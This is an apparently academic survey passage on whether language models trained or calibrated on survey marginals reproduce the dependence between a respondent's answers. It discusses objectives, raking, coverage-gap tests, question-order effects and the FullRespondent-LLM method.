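### Why the score misses dependence within groups

This test uses correlations between subgroup means, which Robinson called ecological correlations. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that the score therefore cannot detect dependence within subgroups.

In any set of simulated respondents, you can shuffle the answers to each question separately among the members of each subgroup. Each respondent then has a random mixture of other members' answers, but every subgroup still contains the same answers to each question, so its means don't change. The score depends only on those means, so it doesn't change either.

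The proof also applies to human data. Shuffling answers within subgroups separates the answers each person gave, yet the shuffled data still score exactly 1 against the original. In the age example, shuffling would lower the share saying yes to both from 40% to about 34% without changing any of the four subgroup shares.

Kumagae and Kaneko also confirmed this in practice. A simple program that drew every answer independently from each group's human marginals scored 0.994, compared with 0.995 for two halves of the human data. A program that also imitated the correlations between answers within each group scored slightly lower, at 0.982, even though its simulated respondents were closer to real people in the study's coverage tests.

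The proof implies that a model that matched every subgroup marginal exactly would have the right means and therefore a perfect correlation score. The reversal can occur only while the marginals are still wrong, and it occurs because the two measures are sensitive to different errors. Suppose 52% of men and 48% of women support each of two policies. One model gets the first policy right but swaps the men's and women's figures for the second. Its marginals are off by only 2 percentage points on average, but its correlation across the two groups is −1 instead of +1. Another model puts support for both policies at 90% among men and 10% among women, so its marginals are off by 38 points, but its correlation is still +1.

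Williams and colleagues' results show that subgroup marginals can improve while the pattern of differences between groups gets worse. The results don't measure whether each simulated person holds the right combination of views, and they couldn't, because the answers were sampled one question at a time. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that averaging by subgroup loses information, and they suggest having the model complete whole questionnaires, with each answer depending on the earlier ones, and calculating the correlations across individual respondents. Shuffling answers within subgroups would then change the correlations.

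## What do distributional alignment objectives teach a model about the joint?

The usual training objective for distributional alignment compares a model with people one question at a time. It can teach the model how each answer varies between the groups named in its prompts, but its value does not depend on how one person's answers go together. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, use the objective

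L(θ) = average over questions q and groups g of KL(human shares ‖ model shares)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and both sets of shares are for question q in group g. To find the model's shares, they give it a prompt that describes the group and asks the question, then read off the probability of each option letter.

### Two models with the same loss

In the two-question example, two models could both answer yes to A 60% of the time and yes to B 50% of the time when asked each question alone, so both would have a loss of zero. They could still differ when the prompt for B includes the answer to A. The first model might answer yes to B 67% of the time after a yes to A and 25% after a no, as in the true table, while the second answers yes to B 50% of the time either way. Both losses would still be zero because no training prompt contains an earlier answer.

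The same argument works for any number of questions. The loss depends on θ only through the single-question shares, so two models with the same shares have the same loss even if their joint distributions differ. Minimizing the loss therefore does not favor the model with the correct dependence between answers.

Training on individual answers instead of published percentages doesn't change what a model learns about the joint. The loss for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Huang and colleagues point out that, averaged over many people, this loss equals the entropy of the human shares, a constant, plus the KL divergence. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes such training on three large surveys, with up to 4.7 million examples from the General Social Survey alone. Those surveys contain linked answers, but the prompts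 give only a few background traits, such as education and race, so the training discards the links between one opinion and another.

The objective teaches the model how answers depend on whatever the prompt mentions. If the groups include conservatives and liberals, the model learns how each opinion varies with ideology. A developer could extend this by treating "people who said yes to A" as a group. The human share for B in that group is 67%, so the second model would no longer have a loss of zero. But calculating that 67% requires linked data, and the number of question pairs grows quickly. Suh and colleagues' 3,229 training questions form about 5.2 million pairs.

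If a model trained on single questions gets other dependence right, the information must come from its pretraining, from the persona descriptions in its prompts, or from generalisation across questions. Pretraining is a plausible source, since people often express several opinions in the same text. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cites a 2025 finding by Ma and Powell that language models predict the associations between pairs of attitudes fairly well. Generalisation could also help, because a model that has learned how conservatives answer thousands of questions may infer that two answers popular among conservatives tend to come from the same people.

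Fine-tuning could also damage dependence that the model had already learned. Raking leaves odds ratios unchanged, but fine-tuning may change them because it updates parameters that affect every prompt, including those that contain earlier answers.

### The joint distribution depends on how researchers sample

A set of single-question probabilities does not define a joint distribution until researchers decide how to generate complete respondents. The simplest way is to ask each question separately with the same prompt. The joint distribution is then a product:

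P(y₁, …, yₘ) = p₁(y₁) × … × pₘ(yₘ)

Every odds ratio is 1. If T is the true joint distribution, the error splits into two parts:

KL(T‖P) = Σ KL(Tⱼ‖pⱼ) + KL(T‖product of T's marginals)

Here Tⱼ is the true marginal for question j. Training on marginals reduces the first part, so it improves the joint distribution. The second part, which is 0.086 in the two-question example, measures the dependence in the population, and this training cannot reduce it.

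Researchers can also use many personas and ask each one every question separately. If persona k has weight w_k, then

P(y₁, …, yₘ) = Σ w_k × p₁(y₁|k) × … × pₘ(yₘ|k)

The answers are independent within each persona, so all the covariance between two answers comes from differences between personas. With the two age groups from the earlier example as personas, 34% say yes to both, while the true figure is 40%.

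More sharply divided personas can do better. Suppose one says yes to A 85% of the time and to B 90% of the time, and the other says yes 35% and 10% of the time. An equal mixture of the two reproduces the true table exactly. With enough personas, a mixture can represent any joint distribution, because each persona could stand for one complete set of answers. But the right personas are hard to find. Both of these mixtures have overall marginals of 60% and 50%, so a developer cannot use those marginals to choose between them.

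The third option is to have the model answer in sequence, with its earlier answers in the prompt. By the chain rule of probability,

P(y₁, …, yₘ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂|y₁) × … × p(yₘ|y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

When a model answers questions in a fixed order, with each answer conditioned on the earlier ones, its answers follow a valid joint distribution that can contain any kind of dependence. But single-question training covers only the first factor, which is the distribution of the first answer. For example, the model might say yes to A 60% of the time, then yes to B 80% of the time after a yes to A and 20% of the time after a no. In that case, 56% of simulated respondents would say yes to B, even if the model says yes exactly 50% of the time when asked B alone. Answering in sequence can therefore distort marginals that were correct after training.

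Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tried sequential answering on models without this kind of training. Starting from a blank form, each model answered 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US census survey. For every model, a classifier could distinguish the simulated records from real census records with more than 90% accuracy. With equal numbers of real and simulated records, that implies a total variation distance of at least 0.8. The models' marginals were also poor, so the test does not isolate errors in the dependence between answers.

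Earlier researchers found that GPT-3 could predict one of a person's answers fairly well from that person's other, real answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean a model can generate realistic respondents. A model that fills out a survey from scratch can condition only on its own earlier answers, and any mistake becomes part of the next prompt.

### Training on complete questionnaires

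With linked data, developers can train on the likelihood of each person's complete set of answers:

average of −log P(y₁, …, yₘ) = entropy of T + KL(T‖P)

The entropy is constant, so the loss has its only minimum at the true joint distribution. In the two-question example, the loss is 1.280 for the true table and 1.366 for the independent table. The single-question objective is zero for both tables.

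*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on data from more than 40 sources, many of which contain several answers from the same person. The model reads a description followed by that person's question-and-answer pairs in random order, and the loss covers every answer. The first answer teaches the model a marginal, since only the description and the question precede it. Each later answer teaches it a conditional distribution given the earlier ones.

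The test used people from the World Values Survey, which was not in the training data, with up to 21 answers per person. This training lowered the average loss of Google's Gemma 3 12B from 1.50 to 1.36, and two other models improved by similar or larger amounts. Accuracy in predicting the exact answer hardly changed for two of the three models. The lower loss is encouraging, but it could come from better marginals, better use of a person's earlier answers, or both.

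In a more informative comparison, they trained on the same data but applied the loss only to the first answer in each sequence, which turns the method into a single-question objective. On tests of distributional alignment, which use one question at a time, this version did as well as the full method, with average divergences of 0.067 and 0.069. When the models had earlier answers to use, the single-question version's loss on multiple-choice questions was about 3% higher than the full method's. The usual alignment score could not show that the model had received less training on linked answers.

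### When the order of questions changes the result

A language model produces each conditional answer from a separate prompt, and those answers may not fit any single joint distribution. Suppose that a model reproduces the true table when it answers A first. When it answers B first, it says yes to B half the time, then yes to A 70% of the time after a yes and 50% of the time after a no. The two orders give:

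| | Yes to both | Yes to A only | Yes to B only | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| B first | 35% | 25% | 15% | 25% |

Both rows have the right marginals, but the odds ratio is 6 in the first and 2.3 in the second. In a single joint distribution, the odds ratio is the same whether we condition on A or on B, so these conditional answers are incompatible. Wu and Xiao note that statisticians know this problem from multiple imputation, where separate models fill in the missing answers to different questions.

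The disagreement sets a minimum on the error. Let P and Q be the joint distributions from the two orders, and let D be the total variation distance between them. By the triangle inequality, any true distribution T satisfies

D ≤ TV(P, T) + TV(Q, T)

so at least one of the two distances on the right must be D/2 or more. Here D is 10%, which means that at least one order is wrong by 5% or more. Both orders can be within a tolerance of ε only if D is at most 2ε. Wu and Xiao use this as a check that requires no linked human answers to the questions being reordered, and the two orders disagreed in both cases they tried.

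A small D proves much less, because a model that ignores its earlier answers gives the same independent distribution in every order, which makes D zero. Averaging over random orders produces one joint distribution whose error is no larger than the average error of the separate orders, but it can still be wrong. The bound also assumes that both orders have the same target. People's answers sometimes depend on question order, and then a simulation should use the survey's order.

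### What the current methods can learn from their data

When Sorensen and colleagues defined distributional pluralism in 2024, they knew of no alignment procedure that explicitly aimed at it. They suggested pretraining on more text from the target population or training on its survey data, but said it was unclear how well training on survey data would carry over to new questions. Their definition would require the right joint distribution if the prompt were a whole questionnaire and the response a complete set of answers, but in most later methods the prompt is a single question.

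Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven models on country-level results from the World Values Survey. A typical example gives the shares of people in Andorra who are very, somewhat, not very or not at all interested in politics. Such data can teach a model how each answer varies by country, and therefore the part of the covariance between two answers that comes from differences between countries, but not how the two answers covary among people within a country such as Andorra.

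The models seem to have only partly learned even the differences between countries. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, average similarity to the human shares rose from 0.61 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. When Cao and colleagues replaced the country in each prompt with a random one, the score was still 0.79, so most of the improvement came from learning how people in general answer these questions. All the models also varied less between countries than people do, which would tend to shrink the covariance between countries.

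SubPOP, a dataset by Suh and colleagues, does the same for 22 groups within the US, such as people who live in the South. It contains about 70,000 sets of answer shares. Fine-tuning on it brought models 32% to 46% closer to the human shares than the best alternatives, and the improvement extended to surveys and groups outside the training data. Each group is defined by a single trait, so the data can constrain how answers vary with region or education, but not how they vary across combinations of the two.

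Combinations of traits are the focus of Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*. They start from individual records that contain five or six background traits and one answer, and work in two stages:

1. Fine-tune the model to match the answer shares for each combination of traits.
2. Estimate how the answers shift when one trait changes, for example from rural to urban, by pooling all pairs of groups that differ only in that trait. Then train the model to reproduce those shifts.

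The second stage assumes that a trait shifts the answers in the same way whatever the person's other traits are. This resembles an MRP model without interactions. It helps small groups through similar partial pooling, but it could smooth away real interactions. For Qwen3-4B, the average distance from the full survey was 0.135 for the raw training sample, 0.121 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.106 after both stages. The data constrain how each answer depends on the traits, but no training example contains two opinions from the same person.

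Some recent post-training tries to correct the narrow spread of chat models' outputs. Told that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, one small model gave heads a probability of 67.8%, as Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, report. They use reinforcement learning to draw many answers to the same prompt and reward each answer by

2 × (target share − share among the other samples)

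If the target for A is 60% yes and 48 of 64 samples are yes, each yes gets a reward of about −0.29 and each no gets about +0.32. On average, these rewards push the model's shares of yes and no answers towards the target. After training, the probability of heads fell to 4.1%.

The reward compares many samples, but each is a separate answer to the same prompt, so the target is still a marginal. The target is also a marginal when answers are open-ended. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* splits an answer such as "road signs" into a sequence of tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates. This makes the training target a joint distribution over tokens, but all the tokens belong to the answer to one question.

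In principle, each sample in Arabi and colleagues' method could be a complete questionnaire. To set the target shares, the developer would then need data that link each respondent's answers across questions. The rewards would also be very noisy, because ten yes-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers and most sets would appear once or not at all among 64 samples.

### Calibrating simulated people after training

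*SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) corrects a language model's output without changing the model. It uses "digital twins", simulated people whose prompts describe particular real people, to predict answers to a question that no human has yet answered. The method has one version for linked human answers and another for marginals.

When each real person's answers to older questions are linked, the method fits a regression on the language model's simulated twins to predict the new answer from the older ones, then applies it to the real people's older answers. For ratings by 500 users of the film site MovieLens, this raised the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings from 0.35 to 0.52. The human data show how the older answers relate to each other, but their relationship to the new answer comes entirely from the language model.

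The results suggest that a model can contain useful information about dependence even when its individual predictions are poor. In a second test with 13 kinds of twins, those from a fine-tuned model had the lowest correlation with real answers before calibration (0.06) and the highest after (0.30). Fan and colleagues prove that the method works if the relationships between the twins' answers to different questions also hold among people. Researchers can't check this condition for a new question until some people have answered it. The regression also predicts an average answer for each person, without the usual individual variation, so treating the predictions as real answers would overstate how closely the questions are related.

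When only marginals are available for the older questions, Fan and colleagues weight the twins so that their combined answers match those marginals, then use the same weights to predict the new question's marginal. This reduced the prediction's distance from the human shares by 46% to 57% on MovieLens and OpinionQA, a set of US opinion questions.

Like raking, this method reweights whole respondents, but it outputs a single marginal, and its weighted population is not meant to supply a joint distribution. To help match the marginals, it adds artificial respondents who choose the same option for every question, which can create false dependence between answers. For example, if 10% of a simulated population always says yes, 10% always says no, and the rest answer two questions independently, with a 50% chance of yes on each, the odds ratio is 2.25 instead of 1.

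### Why developers use aggregate data anyway

Aggregate data have large practical advantages. Cao and colleagues could cover 65 countries with one public survey, and Suh and colleagues' method needs no individual responses. Polling organisations have often already weighted their published shares to represent the population. Aggregates also reduce privacy risk, because a long list of one person's answers can identify that person even without a name.

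Estimating marginals also takes far fewer respondents than estimating the joint distribution. A random sample of 1,000 people estimates any single share to within about 3 percentage points, but it is far too small to estimate the frequency of each complete set of answers to a long questionnaire. For a developer who wants a model to reflect opinion on one question at a time, collecting linked data would add cost and privacy risk for little benefit.

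Aggregate data can also cover more than one question at a time. A survey organisation that holds linked answers can publish the share of people who said yes to B among those who said yes to A, leaving out groups small enough to identify anyone. Developers could train on those shares with their existing objective by describing the answer to A in the prompt as if it were a background trait. The model would then learn about pairs of answers without its developers handling individual records.

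## How far are language models from human joint distributions once the marginals match?

When a developer calibrates a language model to marginals, the dependence between variables still comes from the model, much as it comes from the sample when a pollster rakes survey data. Kumagae and Kaneko tested that dependence in six models by correcting the models' answers until the marginals matched the human ones. The corrected respondents resembled real people slightly more than independent draws from the human marginals did, but less than draws from a simple statistical model of human dependence. Most other experiments leave the marginals uncorrected, so their results combine errors in the marginals with errors in the dependence.

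### A test with matched marginals

Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions from the World Values Survey, answered by 2,594 people in the US, and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies, answered by 5,453. They divided the respondents into overlapping groups defined by up to eight traits, such as women in their thirties, and kept those with at least 100 people, which left 730 groups from the World Values Survey and 603 from the election studies. For each group, every model generated 100 simulated respondents with the same traits. Each simulated respondent answered the questions one at a time in random order, and each prompt included up to three of that respondent's earlier answers.

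Their measure, the respondent coverage gap, treats a complete set of answers as a point. The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers, with each question scaled from 0 to 1. For a sample of 100 real people from a group, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated respondent.
2. Take the 95th percentile of those distances.
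3. Divide it by the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest other real person.

A score of 1 means the simulated respondents are as close to real people as another human sample would be. A higher score means some real people have no close counterpart among the simulated respondents. When Kumagae and Kaneko replaced the simulated sample with a second human sample, the average score was 1.00 on both surveys.

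They compared the models with three statistical baselines fitted to each group. The first draws each answer independently from the group's marginals. The second mixes two types of respondent, with independent answers within each type. The third, a Gaussian copula, combines the marginals with estimated correlations between pairs of questions.

| | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
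| Six models, before calibration | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Six models, after calibration | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Mixture of two types | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Before calibration, all six models scored worse than independent draws. After calibration, all six scored slightly better than independent draws on both surveys, by more than chance would explain. They closed 7% to 27% of the gap between the independent draws' score and the copula's on the World Values Survey, and 11% to 45% on the Election Studies. By this measure, the calibrated models captured some human dependence, but less than half as much as the copula did.

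The comparison favours the baselines in one respect, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people used for evaluation. The calibrated models also used those people's marginals, so comparing them with independent draws is fair, but the copula used their correlations as well. In groups with at least 200 people, Kumagae and Kaneko refitted the baselines to 100 people and evaluated them on 100 others. On the World Values Survey, the copula's score rose from 1.05 to 1.09, and the independent draws' score rose from 1.16 to 1.17. Part of the copula's advantage therefore came from being fitted to the people used for evaluation, but it was still well ahead of independent draws. This check included the language models only before calibration.

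### How the calibration itself weakens dependence

Kumagae and Kaneko calibrated by changing individual answers. If a model answers yes to a question too often, their method changes a random selection of its yes answers to no, treating each question separately. Unlike raking, this does not preserve odds ratios.

Suppose the two-question example is the truth, with 40% of people saying yes to both questions, and a model says yes too often but has the right odds ratio of 6:

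| | Yes to both | Yes to A only | Yes to B only | No to both | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 72.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 6 |
| After changing answers at random | 32.1% | 27.9% | 17.9% | 22.1% | 1.4 |
| After raking | 40.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 6 |

Both methods produce the right marginals, but changing answers at random removes most of the dependence between A and B, because a changed answer to A is unrelated to the same respondent's answer to B.

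The more answers a calibration method changes, the more dependence it destroys, and these models needed large corrections. Their average distance from the human marginals was 0.31 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance for independent draws, whose only error was sampling noise, was about 0.1. The calibrated answers may therefore be close to independent partly because of the correction. Ordinary raking was impractical because 100 questions impose more constraints than there are weights for 100 simulated respondents. The experiment shows how these models perform after one reasonable kind of calibration, and it probably understates how much they had learned about dependence.

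Developers can also try to match marginals by stating them in the prompt. *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation* describes a small trial in which three models generated individual records from aggregate statistics about hip-fracture patients. The average age was 85.6 years in the real data and 85.6 to 85.8 in the generated data. Other marginals were less accurate, and the correlations and regression results, which were not in the prompt, differed substantially from the real ones. The trial had only one dataset per model, so it is weak evidence about any particular model, but it illustrates that a model may follow the marginals in a prompt without reproducing the correct dependence between variables.

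### Typical people and impossible people

A high coverage gap can come from too little variety or from the wrong kind of variety. To tell these apart, Kumagae and Kaneko also measured the distance in the opposite direction before calibration, from each simulated respondent to the nearest real person, and divided it by the same human distance.

Llama-3.3-70B scored 1.28 for coverage on the World Values Survey but 0.72 in the opposite direction. Its simulated respondents were unusually close to some real person, yet many real people had no simulated respondent near them. Kumagae and Kaneko call this contraction, because the simulated population clusters around typical sets of answers. Google's gemma-4-12B and gemini-3.1-flash-lite showed the same pattern on both surveys.

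Qwen3.5-9B scored 1.35 for coverage on the Election Studies and 1.21 in the opposite direction, so it both missed real people and produced respondents unlike any in the survey. Two OpenAI models, gpt-5.4-nano and gpt-oss-20b, did both too on the Election Studies. On the World Values Survey, all three models scored close to 1 in the opposite direction, but independent draws scored 0.99, so this doesn't prove that the models' respondents were realistic.

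The three contracting models do better if the measure gives less weight to unusual people. With the median distance in place of the 95th percentile, they beat independent draws in five of six comparisons, even without calibration. They could be adequate for simulating a typical voter, but a researcher using them would miss many people with rare combinations of views.

### Do stronger models or longer histories help?

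Both usually help, but no setting that Kumagae and Kaneko tried did as well as the copula. They ran these tests on a smaller set of about 40 groups per survey, again without calibration. Some of the coverage scores were:

| Change | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| From gpt-5.4-nano to gpt-5.4 | 1.27 to 1.20 | 1.39 to 1.26 |
| From gemini-3.1-flash-lite to gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 1.22 to 1.24 | 1.36 to 1.25 |
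| gpt-5.4-nano, from no reasoning to high effort | 1.27 to 1.21 | 1.39 to 1.25 |
| gemma-4-12B, from three earlier answers to all of them | 1.21 to 1.11 | 1.33 to 1.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, from three earlier answers to all of them | 1.28 to 1.24 | 1.27 to 1.16 |
| Independent draws, for comparison | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| Gaussian copula, for comparison | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The larger models improved in three of the four comparisons, but they also contracted more. On the World Values Survey, gpt-5.4 scored 0.69, compared with 0.99 for gpt-5.4-nano. More reasoning had a similar effect. A model that is better at predicting what a given kind of person would say may generate too many people who give that answer. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results don't establish the current limit.

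Including all of a respondent's earlier answers in the prompt lowered the coverage gap for every model on both surveys, but total prompt length then grows with the square of the number of questions. In two cases, gemma-4-12B on the World Values Survey and Llama-3.3-70B on the Election Studies, the model became clearly better than independent draws even with its marginals uncorrected. Calibrating these outputs with a method that preserves odds ratios might improve the results further.

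Changing the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's choices, moved the coverage score by at most 0.033. Generating more respondents helped all methods, since a larger sample is more likely to include someone similar to any given person. With 10,000 simulated respondents for each group of 100 real people, independent draws reached 1.00 on the World Values Survey, while the three models in this test still scored 1.09 to 1.13. Extending the trend suggests the models would need at least half a million simulated respondents per group to reach 1.

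### Associations that are too strong and too weak

The coverage gap summarises 100 answers, so it can't show which associations are wrong. Wu and Xiao looked at individual pairs of questions, using Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each answer option. They compared its output with linked answers to 20 two-option questions from five waves of Pew's American Trends Panel, from 2017 to 2021. In each row below, the odds ratio is for agreement between the two statements.

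| Pair of answers | Survey | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| The economic system is unfair; corporations make too much profit | 6.7 | 9.9 |
| The economic system is unfair; government should ensure health coverage | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| The economic system is unfair; labour unions have a positive effect | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| By 2050 race relations will improve; public education will improve | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| I have traditional values; men and women have similar strengths at work | 0.48 | 0.05 |
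| I have credit-card debt; I have a car loan | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Jev's odds ratio was within the survey's 95% interval in three of the 13 comparisons. It was too far from 1 in five and too close to 1 in the other five, so Jev had no general tendency to overstate or understate dependence.

One of the largest errors was on the question about men and women at work. Among men who said traditional values described them well, 56% saw the sexes as similar in what they are good at, but Jev predicted 16%. Among other men, the figures were 78% in the survey and 81% from Jev. Jev got the direction of the difference right but predicted a gap of 65 points between the two groups, compared with 22 in the survey.

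Jev did contain useful information about how answers depend on each other. For four pairs of questions, Wu and Xiao gave it the true distribution of answers to the first question and compared two ways of predicting the second. The total variation distance from the human joint distribution was between 8% and 23% when the prediction didn't use the first answer, and between 4% and 12% when it did.

In the two-debt example, Jev put the share of people with both debts at 16.1%, while the survey put it at 28.0%. Most of that gap comes from the marginals, because Jev also underestimated how many people had each debt. It gave 43.7% for credit-card debt and 30.6% for car loans, when the survey shares were 52.1% and 40.6%. Raking Jev's table to these survey shares would keep its odds ratio of 1.7 and raise the share with both debts to 24.3%, which is closer to the survey figure than the 21.2% from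 conditional independence given investment ownership. This would remove about two thirds of the original error, and the remaining 3.7 points would come from dependence that is too weak.

Changing the order of the questions also changed the results. Asking about the car loan before the credit-card debt moved 8.8% of the probability to different combinations of answers, and reversing two questions about race relations moved 11.9%. In each case, at least one order must therefore be wrong by at least half that amount.

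The actual errors were larger than this minimum. For the race questions, the joint distributions from the two orders were 24.2% and 30.7% away from the survey. Generating the last two answers separately, so that neither could influence the other, gave an error of 23.1%. A history of generated answers made this simulation worse, unlike in Kumagae and Kaneko's tests. Both results can be true because their score averages over many questions and groups, and a longer history can help on average while still spreading a mistake from one answer to the next in a particular case.

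Wu and Xiao's evidence comes from one version of one model and a small set of questions. They selected the questions by their wording and by whether linked answers were available, chose some follow-up tests after seeing earlier results, and reversed the order in only two cases. The results show that all these errors occur, but the even split between strong and weak associations might not hold for a random set of questions.

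### Why some experiments find too much structure

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, seem to reach a different conclusion. They compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions and estimated the correlations among all the answers. They then measured the overall strength of dependence and how much of the variation a single underlying dimension could explain. By these measures, simulated beliefs were substantially more tightly organised than real ones. The models exaggerated the main dimension and missed the weaker patterns that cut across it.

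In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) found a similar flattening in Europe. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on the traits and values of one real participant in the European Social Survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each respondent. Suchecki and Florès estimated the effective number of dimensions in the answers, which would be 15 if the answers were unrelated and equally variable, and 1 if a single factor determined them all. Real people's answers had 9.7 effective dimensions, compared with 5.0 for Gemini's and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini's.

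By contrast, the answers of Kumagae and Kaneko's calibrated respondents were close to independent. The results are compatible because a model can exaggerate differences between groups while producing too little dependence between answers within each group.

Suppose a model stereotypes the two equal age groups from the earlier example. Among the young, it gives yes shares of 95% for A and 90% for B, when the true shares are 80% and 70%. Among the old, it gives 25% and 10%, when the true shares are 40% and 30%. Its answers to the two questions are independent within each group. Its overall marginals are still exactly right, but 44% of its respondents say yes to both questions, and its overall odds ratio is almost 16 instead of 6. The model therefore shows far too much dependence in the whole population and none within the age groups, where the true odds ratio is about 4.

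Barrie and Cerina's results fit this explanation, because accounting for the personas' traits reduced the dependence among simulated answers far more than among human ones. Suchecki and Florès found that the personas explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in simulated answers as in real ones, measured on the same scale. Asking a model again with the same persona added only about 12% as much variation as the traits leave unexplained in human answers. Kumagae and Kaneko compared people and simulated respondents with the same traits, so exaggerated differences between groups could not add dependence to their scores.

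Calibrating the overall marginals would not correct this stereotyping, because the model in the example already matches them. Calibrating each age group's marginals would correct it, but the overall odds ratio would then fall from almost 16 to about 2, leaving the simulated population with too little dependence instead of too much.

*Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models with seven surveys on a wider range of patterns, including life events such as marriage and the order in which they happen. When prompts contained little information about each person, the models tended to reduce real variety to a few simplified types, which resembles both the contraction and the stereotyping in the other experiments. Preliminary tests suggested that training on data from the relevant field makes the generated populations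 more realistic.

### Averages that hide opposite errors

A single summary of dependence can look right even when most of the associations are wrong. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three older models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1) to simulate whether each of 9,249 respondents to a 2012 US survey of musical taste liked each of 17 genres. For every pair of genres, Ma and colleagues calculated Cramér's V, which for yes-no answers is the absolute value of the correlation.

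The average V over all 136 pairs of genres was 0.247 for the simulated respondents and 0.264 for people. But the correlation between the two sets of values was only 0.06, so the human associations were almost useless for predicting the simulated ones. V for country and bluegrass was 0.33 among people and 0.80 among the simulated respondents, while V for blues and classic rock was 0.40 and 0.04. This comparison may also miss some errors, because V has no sign, so two genres with the same fans can have the same V as two with opposite fans.

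These results don't isolate dependence either, since the models' marginals were very inaccurate. About 97% of simulated respondents liked classic rock, compared with 51% of real ones, and about 74% of simulated respondents liked blues. With those simulated shares, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.3, so the models could not have reproduced the human value of 0.40 however well they captured the dependence. Ma and colleagues also pooled the three models' answers, and differences between the models' tastes add further associations. Comparing odds ratios within each model would better show what calibration could recover.

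Simulated surveys with accurate averages but unreliable relationships between variables are an old problem in this field. Ma and colleagues describe early simulations of the American National Election Studies in which every average was within one standard deviation of the human figure. But researchers who used the simulated answers to estimate how opinions vary with demographic traits would often have reached different conclusions than with human data.

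In all of these experiments, models misplaced dependence, but there was no consistent tendency toward too much or too little overall. Models may misplace it because they rely too heavily on similarity of meaning. Suchecki and Florès found that the trait closest in meaning to a question tended to dominate the simulated answer. That would explain why Jev exaggerated the link between traditional values and views about men and women, and understated the link between two debts, which depends more on people's circumstances than on what the words mean. It wouldn't explain why Jev also understated the link between seeing the economy as unfair and wanting government to ensure health coverage.

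## Can marginal calibration be combined with another source of dependence?

Yes, calibration can supply the marginals while another source supplies the dependence, and the two together recover the true joint distribution if both are right. The dependence could come from a language model trained on linked answers, a small survey, census records from another place, or a theory of how people form opinions. Each source needs its own assumption, and most of these assumptions can be tested with linked data.

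### Learning the shares and the combinations separately

Huang and colleagues apply their theorem about raking in a method called FullRespondent-LLM. It fine-tunes two copies of a language model and combines them in three steps:

1. The share model learns to predict one answer from a person's background and one question. Averaging its predictions over a group, such as women of a certain age in one country, gives that group's marginals.
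2. The questionnaire model learns from linked answers. It predicts each of a person's answers from their background and earlier answers, with the questions in random order. It then generates 16 complete questionnaires for each person in the target population, starting only from their background.
3. Raking weights these questionnaires within each group until their marginals match the share model's. The simulated respondents are whole questionnaires drawn from the weighted pool.

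Raking makes some questionnaires more likely to be drawn but never changes an answer, so in an ideal pool it keeps the questionnaire model's odds ratios.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 21 questions about personal values from round 11 of the European Social Survey (ESS11) and 12 questions about teachers' confidence in their own work from TALIS 2018, an OECD survey. They compared it with two simpler methods, single-question training, in which the model draws every answer independently, and sequential training, in which it answers in a fixed order with earlier answers in the prompt. The table shows the error in complete answer patterns for Qwen3.5-9B, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint and is zero when they are equal.

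| Test | Single-question training | Sequential training | FullRespondent-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESS11, unseen questions | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.021 |
| ESS11, unseen countries | 0.039 | 0.049 | 0.009 |
| ESS11, both unseen | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.045 |
| TALIS, unseen questions | 0.144 | 0.058 | 0.043 |
| TALIS, unseen countries | 0.150 | 0.034 | 0.013 |
| TALIS, both unseen | 0.159 | 0.040 | 0.029 |

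FullRespondent-LLM also had the lowest error in all six tests with a second model, Ministral-3-8B. Sequential training did worse than single-question training on ESS11 because its marginals were less accurate, but much better on TALIS, where the answers are so closely related that treating them as independent causes large errors.

These patterns cover only questions about the same value or skill, two at a time for the unseen ESS11 questions and four at a time for TALIS. For sets of four unseen ESS11 questions about two different values, the errors were 0.099 for single-question training, 0.110 for sequential training and 0.059 for the combination.

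Most of the improvement over sequential training came before the raking step and seems to be due to learning from whole questionnaires in random order. On the unseen ESS11 questions, the questionnaire model alone had an error of 0.028, and raking lowered it to 0.022.

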